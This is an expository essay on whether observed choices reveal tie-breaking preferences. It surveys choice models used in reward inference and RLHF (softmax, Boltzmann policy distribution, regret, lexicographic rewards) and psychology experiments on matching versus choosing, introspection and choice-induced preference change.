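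This is the "money pump", a standard argument against intransitive preferences. It works only if a trader controls the order of the offers and the commuter neither remembers the earlier trades nor foresees the later ones. A commuter choosing among the three routes on an ordinary morning probably faces no such trader. Tversky considered transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but doubted that violating it is necessarily irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and may approximate a person's real preferences very well, as long as nobody arranges the options to exploit it.

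Tversky describes a car salesman whose customer wants the simplest model for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A radio adds another $47 and power brakes another $64. After several more additions, the price is $2,593. The customer may then prefer the simplest car after all, because the extras together are not worth $504, although each one seemed worth buying. The customer loses money by comparing each price with the last one, without having to complete a cycle of trades.

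### Measuring from the best option

One way to remove the cycle is to measure slack from the best available option instead of comparing options two at a time. In Manzini and Mariotti's procedure, a person first discards every option that falls short of the best one by more than the threshold on the first criterion. The person then applies the next criterion to the remaining options in the same way, and continues until one is left.

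When all three routes are open, the fastest takes 10 minutes. The procedure excludes the 14-minute route because it is 4 minutes slower. That leaves the 10- and 12-minute routes, and the commuter takes the 12-minute one because it is quieter. The procedure gives a single answer even though the pairwise choices form a cycle.

However, the answer depends on the menu of available options. If roadworks close the 10-minute route, the best time becomes 12 minutes, which brings the 14-minute route within the slack. The commuter then switches from the 12-minute route to the 14-minute one because a route they were not going to take has closed. An observer who saw only the choices on the two mornings might conclude that the commuter's taste for quiet had changed.

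This dependence has some justification. "No more than 3 minutes slower than the fastest route" is an intelligible rule, and the fastest route depends on which roads are open. Tercan and Prabhu contrast this kind of slack with the absolute thresholds they study. An absolute limit of 13 minutes would keep the commuter on the 12-minute route whether or not the 10-minute one was open. But it would also treat 10 and 13 minutes as equivalent on a day when a helicopter could make the trip in 1, because it does not measure how much worse an option is than the best.

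Measuring from the best option protects the commuter only if they consider all the options together. The trader in permits offers one exchange at a time, so the commuter compares only two routes at once and the cycle returns. The same thing can happen in a sequential problem. A planner with a per-step allowance measures each loss from the best return still possible in its current state. After it accepts a loss, that best return may be lower, and it measures the next loss from there. Losses can therefore add up, which is why the allowance has to be as small as (1 − γ)δ.

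The car buyer could avoid the drift by comparing every price with $2,089. With a slack of $100, they would accept the power steering for $78 but refuse the radio, which would bring the extras to $125. If they measured from the latest price instead, the same slack would let them accept both, and then the brakes.

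## Can observed choices show that a preference broke the tie?

Suppose the trips to the two coffee shops take equally long and the commuter goes to the quiet one, shop B. The choice loses nothing, so it passes any loss threshold. But the commuter may not have chosen B for its quiet or for anything else they like about it.

### Rival explanations

The commuter may have picked B at random, from habit, or because it comes first in a list on their phone. They may have set out for A and missed the turning, or believed that A was closed. B may also have an advantage that the observer left out of the task reward, such as easier parking.

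An observer who can change the situation and watch again can test each of these:

| Explanation | Further observation | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Watch more mornings with equal trips | The commuter goes to each shop about equally often |
| Habit | Close B for a month, then reopen it | The commuter stays with A |
| Position | Reverse the order of the list | The commuter goes to A |
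| Error | Offer a free change of shop on arrival | The commuter accepts |
| False belief | Tell the commuter that A is open | The commuter no longer favours B |
| Omitted benefit | Make parking equally easy at both shops | The commuter no longer favours B |

A commuter who prefers quiet should go to shop B in all six cases, but the tests are not perfect. After a month at shop A, the commuter may have come to like the music, and a commuter who returns to B may be resuming an old habit.

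An observer can change the parking and the music separately to find out which the commuter responds to. Whether either counts as a preference still depends on R, which includes neither.

An observer who has seen only one trip can't run any of these tests. Danan notes that economists usually assume instead that an indifferent person will visibly randomise, so anyone who simply takes B must strictly prefer it. Danan finds this assumption hard to justify, because a commuter who thinks the choice doesn't matter might as well take B, toss a coin in their head, or let a friend decide.

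Danan reports that experimenters seldom use Savage's small-bonus test and usually let participants randomise or delegate the choice instead. One possible defence of this practice is that no real bonus is infinitely small, but Danan thinks an approximate test could still be an improvement. For example, if people's strict preferences seem to violate a standard axiom, the experimenter could add a small bonus and check whether the violation remains.

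The commuter may also have been unable to compare the shops, and gone to B because they had to go somewhere. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* argues that choices can sometimes distinguish this inability from indifference, if we weaken the standard consistency axiom for choices.

### Eight mornings out of eight

Repetition is the easiest further test. Suppose the commuter goes to B on all eight mornings when the trips are equal. If they tossed a fair coin each morning, the probability of going to the same shop every time would be

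2 × (1/2)⁸ = 1/128

The calculation includes a factor of 2 because eight trips to A would have been just as striking. Random selection is a poor explanation, at least if the observer chose this commuter in advance, because among 1,000 commuters who toss coins, about eight will look this consistent.

Mild preferences are harder to detect. Someone who goes to B three times out of four will typically make six of eight trips to B. But a commuter who tosses a coin has a 29% chance of making at least six of the eight trips to the same shop, so this result would not rule out chance.

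Eight identical choices are strong evidence only against the explanation that the commuter tosses a coin every morning. A commuter who tossed a coin on the first morning and then stuck with the result would produce the same run. If the observer predicted B beforehand because it is quiet, eight choices of B are twice as likely under a firm preference for quiet as under this habit, since the first toss could have come up A. All of that evidence comes from the first morning, because under both explanations the other seven choices are certain once the first is B.

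It would be more informative to watch the commuter's first choice in eight different towns, each with a new pair of equally distant shops. A habit of going to a particular shop can't explain those choices. If the commuter picked at random each time, the probability of finding the quieter shop in all eight towns would be 1/256. (A habit of going to whichever shop is on the left could still explain them, unless the observer made sure that the quiet shop was sometimes on the right.)

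### The softmax rule

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually rely on an assumed choice rule instead of separate tests for each explanation. The most common one is the softmax or Boltzmann rule, which gives each action a the probability

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

where the sum covers all available actions a′. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly the person responds to differences in value. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person takes the best action more and more reliably.

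If two options tie, each has probability 1/2 whatever β is. The rule doesn't depend on past choices, so even after a hundred trips to B, the probability of choosing B the next morning is still 1/2. It can describe someone who always breaks the tie in favor of B only if B has a higher value than A.

If d is the extra value of B, the probability of going to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). If the commuter goes to B on seven mornings out of eight, the best fit is βd = ln 7, or about 1.95. If they go to B on all eight, there is no best fit, because a larger d always makes the observations more probable. The estimate of d then grows without limit unless the method penalises large rewards. A commuter who picked B by a single coin toss and never reconsidered would therefore seem to have a very strong preference for B.

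An observer using softmax can also infer a preference where there isn't one, because softmax's predictions depend on how the observer counts the options. Suppose three almost identical paths go round the left side of a pond and one goes round the right, all equally long. Softmax gives each path probability 1/4, so it predicts that people go left three times out of four. A walker who doesn't care about the side would presumably go right about half the time, and to explain this, an observer using softmax with β = 1 would have to give the right-hand path a bonus of about 1.1. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposed a rule that takes the similarity of paths into account. In its four-path example, the rule gives three paths probability 1/6 each and the fourth 1/2, and its predictions were closer to the observed proportions than softmax's.

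*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) extends the model by replacing the constant β with a function β(s), so that a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. This may describe mistakes better, but it doesn't help with ties, because equal values multiplied by the same β(s) stay equal and the options remain equally likely.

### People who deviate consistently

The difficulty with softmax extends beyond ties. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) points out that people often have systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, which make them deviate in the same way repeatedly rather than at random.

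*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person with three routes to the office, worth 4, 5 and 1. The person takes the first route four days in a row. Softmax applied to whole routes still gives a 72% probability that they will take the route worth 5 on the fifth day. As long as the reward function is fixed, observing more choices does not change this prediction.

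Their solution is to apply the exponential rule to policies instead of trajectories. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each policy π a weight that increases with its expected return J(π):

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

The observer then updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Each day on the first route raises the weight of policies that favour it, and after four days the model predicts that route with 73% probability.

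A tie shows clearly how this works. If two routes have equal reward, every way of dividing one's mornings between them has the same expected return, so J favours none of them. The prediction depends on the starting weights that the model gives policies before considering reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* uses a Dirichlet distribution for these, with a parameter α which, when small, favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state. For two tied routes, the probability that someone who has taken route B on all n previous mornings takes it again is

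(n + α) / (n + 2α)

With α = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, this is 50% on the first morning, 86% after one trip and 98% after eight. The reward function never changes, so a person can break a tie consistently while R̂ equals R, which Tripathi's condition for preference doesn't allow.

However, the model doesn't explain why the person is consistent. Laidlaw and Dragan list biases, muscle memory and limited computation among the possible causes, and a taste for quiet would produce the same consistency. The commuter's trips to the quiet shop in this town also wouldn't help the exact model predict their choice in the next one, because noise is not part of the reward and the starting weights for the two choices are independent. Someone who really likes quiet would probably choose a quiet shop there too.

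Laidlaw and Dragan first tested their model on simulated people who carried apples round an obstacle and had a usual direction for each leg of the trip. The most consistent people always went their usual way, while the least consistent chose a direction at random each time. The model was particularly good at predicting the most consistent people. It predicted even those who chose at random better than softmax did, because softmax gave some probability to turning back halfway, which none of the simulated people did.

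The second test used recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Softmax predicted their moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did almost as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. In some situations, players repeated the same suboptimal move each time, and the model learned to predict it. Laidlaw and Dragan assumed throughout that the reward was known, and left inferring rewards with this model to future work.

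A more recent model, from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), includes habit explicitly. It adds a number b to the exponent of whichever action the agent took last time, so a positive b makes repetition more likely. The model also allows for limited planning and for occasional choices unrelated to value, and it estimates all of these together with the agent's preferences.

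Applied to the two coffee shops, with β = 1, a habit and a preference of similar strength make these predictions:

| | Chance of B after a trip to B | Chance of B after a trip to A |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition bias of 2, no preference | 88% | 12% |
| Extra value of 2 for B, no repetition bias | 88% | 88% |

As long as the commuter keeps going to B, the observer sees only the first column, where the rows agree. A single day when B is closed and the commuter has to use A makes the second column relevant. The calculation requires variation in past choices, and a person with a very strong habit provides little.

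Abels and colleagues applied their model to language models playing three games in which private gain can conflict with other people's income or with the environment. They told each language model how its partner would behave, so that it and the observer had the same description of the partner. Otherwise, a language model that misjudged its partner could have seemed selfish or generous. Estimating preferences and imperfect decision-making together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a model fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. These results don't show how much of human consistency is habit, but researchers could apply the method to people.

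### Equal sums, unequal regret

The benefit that an observer leaves out may also be a later reward that is already part of the task. The regret model from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* takes such rewards into account, whereas the usual account only adds up the rewards within each segment of behaviour. For a segment without chance events,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

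where V is the best return still available from a state. Both accounts turn a difference between two segments into a probability with the softmax formula.

For example, a van is five moves from its destination and each move gives a reward of −1. We can ignore the reward for arriving, since it adds the same amount to both values of V. One segment takes the van two moves closer and the other takes it two moves further away. The rewards in each add up to −2, so the usual account predicts an even split. But V is −5 at the start and either −3 or −7 at the end, so the regrets are

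- towards the destination: −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0
- away from it: −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4

and the regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time. An observer who looked only at the sums might conclude that people have a taste for driving towards destinations.

To compare the accounts, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. They told participants that reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, coins were worth $1, and roadblocks cost $1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers, along with all data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred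 hitting a sheep. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

They scored each account by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers. Guessing even odds every time gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer a person gave. Regret fits better than summed reward, but most of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained.

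A second analysis tested whether people respond to where a segment starts and ends when the difference in summed reward stays the same. They did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. But the sums in these pairs differed by 1 or 2, because only those differences had enough informative comparisons. The result supports the idea that people look beyond the sum, but it does not directly test how they choose when the sums are equal.

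The choice of model also affected the rewards that an algorithm learned from these answers. With small samples, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With the largest samples, both models did so, although the regret model usually still had a slight advantage. The model based on summed rewards has a more basic weakness when all segments are equally long. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes both sums by the same amount, so the comparisons can't distinguish a reward of −1 per move from a reward of +1. An agent that learned the positive reward would avoid the destination and drive around forever.

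Using regret removes only the ties that come from stopping the calculation too early. If two routes start at the same point, finish the task and involve no chance, the regret model makes the same prediction as the summed-reward model. The six routes across the grid all have zero regret, so the model predicts that people will take each equally often.

### Asking a different question

People can also change how they compare segments without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a chosen account more closely. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on such comparisons.) They taught everyone the rewards of the game, as in the earlier study, and then compared each treated group with a control group:

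| Treatment | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each segment's sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Reword the question | 9 | Significant | Slight, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. The control group was also close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

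The last treatment is the most relevant to ties. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgement by summed reward, and a third group which path reflected better decision-making. When two segments have equal sums, "same" is the natural answer to the question about outcomes, but it may not be for the question about decision-making. Someone who picks one segment when asked "Which path do you prefer?" could be breaking a tie between the sums, or could have been comparing decisions and never seen a tie.

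Rewording the question doesn't always work as intended. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider both the rewards collected so far and the position reached. The answers did not shift significantly towards that standard, but did shift significantly towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck. Most groups had only nine or ten people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

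### Inferring priorities and slack together

Regret and summed reward each put all options on a single scale. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, instead infer several reward functions in order of priority, with a tolerated difference for each. On criterion i, the probability that option x is significantly better than option y is

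1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

Here rᵢ is the reward on that criterion, εᵢ is the slack and αᵢ controls how consistent the person is. Swapping x and y gives the probability that y is significantly better. The remaining probability is the chance that the person sees no significant difference and so consults the next criterion.

Let α = 3 and ε = 1 for both time and quiet, and let shop B be 2 units quieter. If the trips are equally long, the commuter sees no significant difference in time with probability 0.905 and then favours B for its quiet with probability 0.953. Including the small chance that they mistakenly think B is faster, the total probability of favouring B is 0.91. If B is 2 units slower, this probability falls to about 0.05. Making B even quieter hardly raises it, whereas a commuter who traded quiet against time would favour B again once it was quiet enough.

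The method estimates ε from the choices along with the other parameters, which gives it a way to measure slack that the tie-breaker account lacks. The added-cost test does something similar by deliberately changing the difference between options, whereas this method can use whatever mix of small and large differences the data contain. But the estimate is reliable only if people do decide in this order.

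Hüyük and colleagues first simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and their second was to keep the tumour small. A lexicographic model with slack, trained on 1,000 of their comparisons, predicted new ones with 92.4% accuracy. A single reward function learned from the same comparisons reached 89.1%, and one learned from treatment records reached 88.1%. This result is unsurprising, since the experts themselves followed a lexicographic rule with slack. But the lexicographic model also did best, by a smaller margin, when a single reward function generated the comparisons, because a single reward function is a special case of the model. Better prediction alone therefore doesn't show that a person has strict priorities.

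They applied the method to real decisions about who received a donated liver in the United States in 2019, using data on 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each possible match by the patient's need, estimated from survival without a transplant, and by its benefit, the extra days of life the organ would bring. The first reward function depended almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. When one patient's need was greater by more than about 65 days, no difference in benefit could outweigh it. A single reward function fitted to the same data implied that about 1.6 days of extra benefit always made up for one day of need.

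When the differences in need and benefit were both small, the method found a region of indifference, where choices were mostly random with respect to these two criteria. The model included no other criteria, so something else could have decided those cases.

The order of priorities matches how American hospitals allocate livers. The system offers an organ according to how sick patients are, and clinicians may turn it down to wait for one that would benefit their patient more. But the estimated slack is hard to interpret as a tie that anyone perceived, because it combines an allocation rule with the decisions of many clinicians. It may be that none of them thought two patients were equally in need when their need differed by 60 days.

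## What do people do when they choose between options they have rated equal?

Watching someone choose does not reveal whether they thought the options were equal. Psychologists have tried a more direct method, in which people adjust two options until they seem equally good and later choose between them. If a matched pair is a real tie and people choose at random, they should take each option about half the time.

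Many theories of choice from the 1950s and 1960s made this prediction, but the psychologist Paul Slovic doubted it. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974), he predicted that people would take the option that was better on the more important attribute. He tested this in four experiments and published them in a journal article the following year.

### Baseball players, routes and typists

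In the first experiment, 41 male students at the University of Michigan read about two baseball players described only by their batting averages and home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and the students filled it in so that the players would be equally valuable to their teams. They did the same for two teams described by their records against the first-place and last-place teams. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked sets of four players and four teams that included the matched pairs. Slovic used the long gaps and many unrelated tasks to make it hard to remember earlier answers.

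He assumed that batting average mattered more than home runs, and that results against the best team mattered more than results against the worst.

| | Option better on the important attribute ranked higher both times | One each way | Other option ranked higher both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| Teams | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected if students ranked at random | 10.25 | 20.5 | 10.25 |

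The second experiment used ten pairs and 101 students at the University of Oregon. In one pair, the options were an 8-mile route to work that took 35 minutes and an 18-mile route that took 21 minutes. One number in each pair was again missing. After matching the pairs and doing an unrelated task, the students chose an option from each pair, and a week later they chose again.

On average, 78% of the first choices went to the option that was better on the attribute the student considered more important. The figure was 79% for the routes, and ranged from 64% for athletes compared by chin-ups and sit-ups to 88% for gift packages of cash and coupons. When the students chose again, 80% of their choices were the same.

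That consistency is less informative than it seems, because small errors in the students' matching answers could also produce it. Most estimates are slightly wrong, and if these were, one option in each pair was really a little better for the student, and we would expect the student to choose it both times. But random errors would favour each option about equally often. In the first experiment, 28 students ranked the players the same way twice, so random errors should have divided them roughly 14 to 14, but the actual split was 22 to 6. Errors in matching could explain that split only if they were biased against the more important attribute.

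Slovic tried to rule out this possibility. In the third experiment, he trained 14 student smokers to draw indifference curves, which connect the combinations of money and cigarettes that they considered as good as a reference bundle. Part of their pay depended on the curves, to encourage them to draw carefully. They then chose between pairs of bundles from the same curve, knowing that they would receive one of their choices.

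Slovic excluded five of the 14 people because the curves they drew depended too much on the reference bundle. Of the other nine, five took the bundle with more money in 75% to 96% of pairs. A sixth always chose one particular bundle when it was available and otherwise took more money, and a seventh usually took more cigarettes. The last two had no consistent preference, and one of them said he had chosen at random.

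In the fourth experiment, Slovic asked 11 staff at his research institute to choose between two typists, one faster and the other neater. Instead of having them match the options, he told them to assume that these advantages exactly cancelled out. Ten chose the neater typist.

However, people who are told that two options are equal may not regard them as equal. In follow-up interviews with six more employees, one refused to choose and suggested a coin toss, while the other five chose the neater typist. One of the five first argued that neat work was a sign of intelligence. The interviewer replied that the two typists were equal even after counting this. The employee then agreed that speed could not make up for quality, later conceded that it could, and still chose the neater typist. This employee probably never accepted that the typists were equal.

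### Choices that are easy to defend

Slovic argued that people choose options they can easily justify to themselves and others. "It was better on what matters most" is a simple reason that doesn't require working out how much speed is worth a given amount of neatness. One of the employees pointed out that other people would see the quality of a finished page but not know how quickly someone had typed it.

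Slovic left open when this need for justification affects choices. It might act only as a tie-breaker when nothing else settles the choice, or it might influence choices generally, so that people sometimes reject an option they would otherwise have rated higher. He found some support for the second possibility in a case study of "Zero Defects", a programme adopted by more than 12,000 firms to get employees to do every job right the first time. Many firms found that as quality rose, productivity fell and they missed deadlines, and a high percentage dropped the programme. But this is weak evidence about individual choice, since the firms may have failed to foresee these problems.

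### The prominence effect

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic studied the difference between matching and choosing more generally in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). People give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose than when they match, a pattern now called the prominence effect.

One problem concerned road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% took X. Other people saw the same figures without the cost of X, and filled in the cost that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million would find X too expensive at $55 million, and so would prefer Y. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

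Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Two thirds of the people who chose acted as if a life was worth at least that much, while nearly everyone who matched gave an answer implying that a life was worth less.

The effect extends beyond these two tasks. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that judgments of how strongly people preferred one option resembled choices, while putting a monetary value on each option resembled matching. Ratings on a scale fell in between. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the more important attribute more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

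This would make matched pairs unreliable as ties, because choosing between two options encourages a different weighting than making them equal does.

### Choosing whom to treat

In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in moral decisions. Participants imagined allocating money to medical projects. In one dilemma, they decided how many male patients one project would have to treat to be as attractive as another that treated 100 female patients. Other dilemmas compared children with adults, fellow citizens with foreigners, and present patients with future ones. Later, the participants chose between the projects they had matched.

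After exclusions, the first study had 940 people in Sweden who did the matching task, and 150 of them also made the choices at least a month later. The second had 435 Americans, who made their choices immediately after matching. In both studies, Erlandsson and colleagues told people to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive, and they gave the Americans a random number generator. The researchers did not record how many people followed this advice.

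| Groups compared | Valued equally when matching (Sweden) | Of these, chose the first group | Valued equally when matching (US) | Of these, chose the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 88% | 84% | 95% | 82% |
| Fellow citizens or foreigners | 76% | 94% | 81% | 90% |
| Children or adults | 31% | 82% | 57% | 88% |
| Present or future patients | 19% | 100% | 15% | 98% |

Most people in the first row said a man's life and a woman's life counted the same, then chose to treat 100 women rather than 100 men. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people mainly wanted to give answers they could defend. They think valuing everyone equally is the most acceptable answer in a matching task, but a forced choice does not allow it, so people took the option that seemed easier to justify.

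Other participants had already valued one group more highly when matching. Among those who valued children more, 73% of the Swedes and 83% of the Americans chose to treat the smaller number of children rather than the larger number of adults. Someone who thinks that treating 100 children is as good as treating 150 adults has already expressed a preference for children, so there seems to be no reason to count it again when choosing.

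Erlandsson and colleagues also suggest that people may have started from the 100 patients shown for one project and adjusted the other number too little. Someone who would really need 200 adults to match 100 children might stop at 150, and would then have a good reason to choose the children. That choice would not show a tie-breaking preference, because the person did not value the two projects equally.

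The pattern did not hold in every dilemma. In one, the first project raised patients' chance of survival from 0% to 40%, and the second raised it from 30% to 70%. When matching, most people in both countries valued patients in the second project more highly. When choosing, 79% of the Swedes but only 46% of the Americans took the first project, whose patients would otherwise certainly die. The month between the two tasks in Sweden may have contributed to this difference, although the samples also differed in other ways.

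For comparison, people also chose between two projects that were identical except for their names. In Sweden, 61% chose the one that always appeared first. When the American study varied the order, the split was 47% to 53%, which is consistent with chance. People therefore seem to divide about evenly when only the name differs, which makes it harder to attribute the large majorities in the other dilemmas to being forced to choose.

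### Specialists and the price of safety

People who regularly make trade-offs might match options more accurately. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested 1,217 Swedish adults and 131 people from an international society for specialists in setting health-care priorities. One scenario offered two cancer treatments. The first killed 1% of patients and cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient, while the second killed nobody. Participants gave the cost at which the safer treatment would be equally attractive, and later in the same survey chose between the two treatments, with the safer one at the cost they had given. A second scenario involved a 2% risk of paralysis.

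The general public chose the safer treatment in 90% of cases for cancer and 94% for the risk of paralysis. The specialists did so in 81% and 86%, respectively. Expertise may have reduced the effect but clearly did not remove it.

These figures exclude anyone who did not give the safer treatment a higher cost than the risky one. In the cancer scenario, this left only 660 of the 1,217 members of the public. The exclusion makes sense because a safer treatment that costs no more involves no trade-off, but it means the method couldn't use the answers of nearly half the participants. Some of them may have misunderstood the question or refused to put a price on safety, and the remaining answers are probably not all accurate.

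### A real tie or a product of the method?

Defenders of the tie-breaker account could cite these experiments as evidence. The participants judged two options equal and then mostly chose in a consistent direction, so something other than their overall judgment must have broken the tie. It may have been their need for a reason they could defend, as Slovic suggested.

The other interpretation is that the options were never tied when people chose, because people gave the important attribute more weight in choosing than they had in matching. On this view, the attribute was part of the comparison from the start rather than a tie-breaker applied afterwards.

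The added-cost test could help decide between these interpretations. Suppose a commuter says that a quiet 23-minute trip is as good as a loud 20-minute one, and then chooses the quiet trip. The observer makes the quiet trip longer until the commuter switches, and then repeats the whole procedure with music that is twice as unpleasant:

| | Ordinary music | Music twice as unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
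| Quiet trip judged equal to the loud one | 23 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Switching point if quiet only breaks exact ties | 23 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Switching point with 2 minutes of slack | 25 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Switching point if quiet counts for more in choosing | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |

In the last row, a given amount of quiet is worth 3 minutes when the commuter matches and 5 when they choose, so doubling the unpleasantness doubles both numbers. Slack stays at 2 minutes, assuming it does not grow with the volume of the music. The experiments offered people matched pairs but did not make the chosen option progressively worse, so they can't distinguish the rows.

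The road deaths problem is more helpful because the two programmes were not close to a tie. According to the matching answers, nearly everyone should have thought Y clearly better, yet two thirds of the people who chose between them took X. A preference that only breaks ties could not overturn such a large difference. Different people did the two tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 67%. The second interpretation seems much more plausible here.

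The choice between 100 women and 100 men fits the tie-breaker account better. Many people may sincerely believe that each life counts equally and still have a weak inclination to help women. They may also value women's lives more but have given the more respectable answer. Asking them to choose between 100 women and 101 men, then 105 and so on, would show how many additional men they would leave untreated.

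These results cause a problem for Tripathi's condition that a preference exists only when the human's reward R̂ differs from the task reward R. Writing a reward function is much like matching, because the designer has to decide how many minutes a quiet street is worth, whereas an observer estimates R̂ from choices. If the same person wrote the reward function and then demonstrated the task, R and R̂ could differ because the person used different weights when writing and when demonstrating. Tripathi's method would attribute the difference to a preference, even though the person might say they had wanted the same thing throughout.

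### Asking people why

People can be wrong about what influenced them, so asking them what broke a tie, as Slovic did with the typists, may not reveal the real reason. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people favoured the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one.

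When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson thought people might have favoured what they saw last out of a habit carried over from ordinary shopping, where they look at everything before choosing. The researchers discovered the position effect by accident.

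The stockings were equal, but shoppers who had to name the best pair came to believe that one was better, which is the reverse of a perceived tie. If Tripathi's underlying factor can be anything in the person that explains such a choice, a habit of choosing the last thing seen would count as a preference. That seems wrong, since nothing suggests that any of the shoppers wanted stockings from the right-hand side of a table.

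Researchers disagree about how much the study reveals about self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes. A shopper might know that they compared the stockings and chose a pair, but not know what made that pair seem better. The article also argues that sceptics mistake introspection for reasoning about the decision or looking back on it.

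This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with identifying a tie-breaker, which is a cause of the choice. The explanations people gave for choosing a typist are also limited in this way. They are good evidence of which reasons people find easy to give, the subject of Slovic's theory, but they don't establish that those reasons produced the choice. His correct prediction of which typist people would choose is stronger evidence of the cause.

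### Preferences that come from choosing

Choosing an option may make people like it more, so a preference that seems to explain a choice may have formed afterward. The interpretation of the experiments so far depends on the preference having come first. In a 1956 experiment, Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a portable radio. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep and rated everything again. Her rating of the chosen product tended to rise and her rating of the rejected one to fall, especially when she had originally rated the two similarly.

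Brehm based his explanation on the theory of cognitive dissonance. Giving up a good product is uncomfortable, and people can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the product was not so good. On this view, choosing between products they rate about equally creates some of the preference that later seems to explain the choice.

For decades, researchers treated this gap between the two ratings as evidence that choices change preferences. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that it would appear even if people's preferences never changed. Suppose a woman's real liking is 7 for the toaster and 5 for the radio, but ratings are imprecise and she gives both a 6 at first. She chooses the toaster because she really does like it more. If her second ratings are accurate, the toaster rises to 7 and the radio falls to 5:

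| | First rating | Real liking | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster, chosen | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Radio, rejected | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Her choice reflected a difference that wasn't in her first ratings. On average, the same thing will happen whenever ratings contain errors and choices give further information about what people like. Chen and Risen confirmed this by asking some people to rate the options twice before choosing. The gap still appeared, even though the choice couldn't have affected the earlier ratings.

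Later studies dealt with the objection in two main ways. Some used this order of tasks as a control and measured how much larger the gap was when the choice came between the ratings. Others made sure the choice could not reveal an existing preference. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names would flash on a screen too quickly to read. In fact, the screen showed only meaningless symbols, and the experimenters determined which destination each person had supposedly chosen. People later rated that destination more highly than before, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

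A 2021 analysis by Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing does seem to change preferences modestly, though part of the change in Brehm's original experiment may have been an artefact.

A commuter who tosses a coin to decide between two equally good coffee shops could therefore come to prefer the one the coin picked. A month later, they might walk an extra minute to get there and pass every test for a real preference, including one that rules out habit. The preference would help explain the later trips but not the first one. An observer who saw only the later trips would correctly infer that the commuter prefers that shop, but would be wrong to think this preference broke the original tie.

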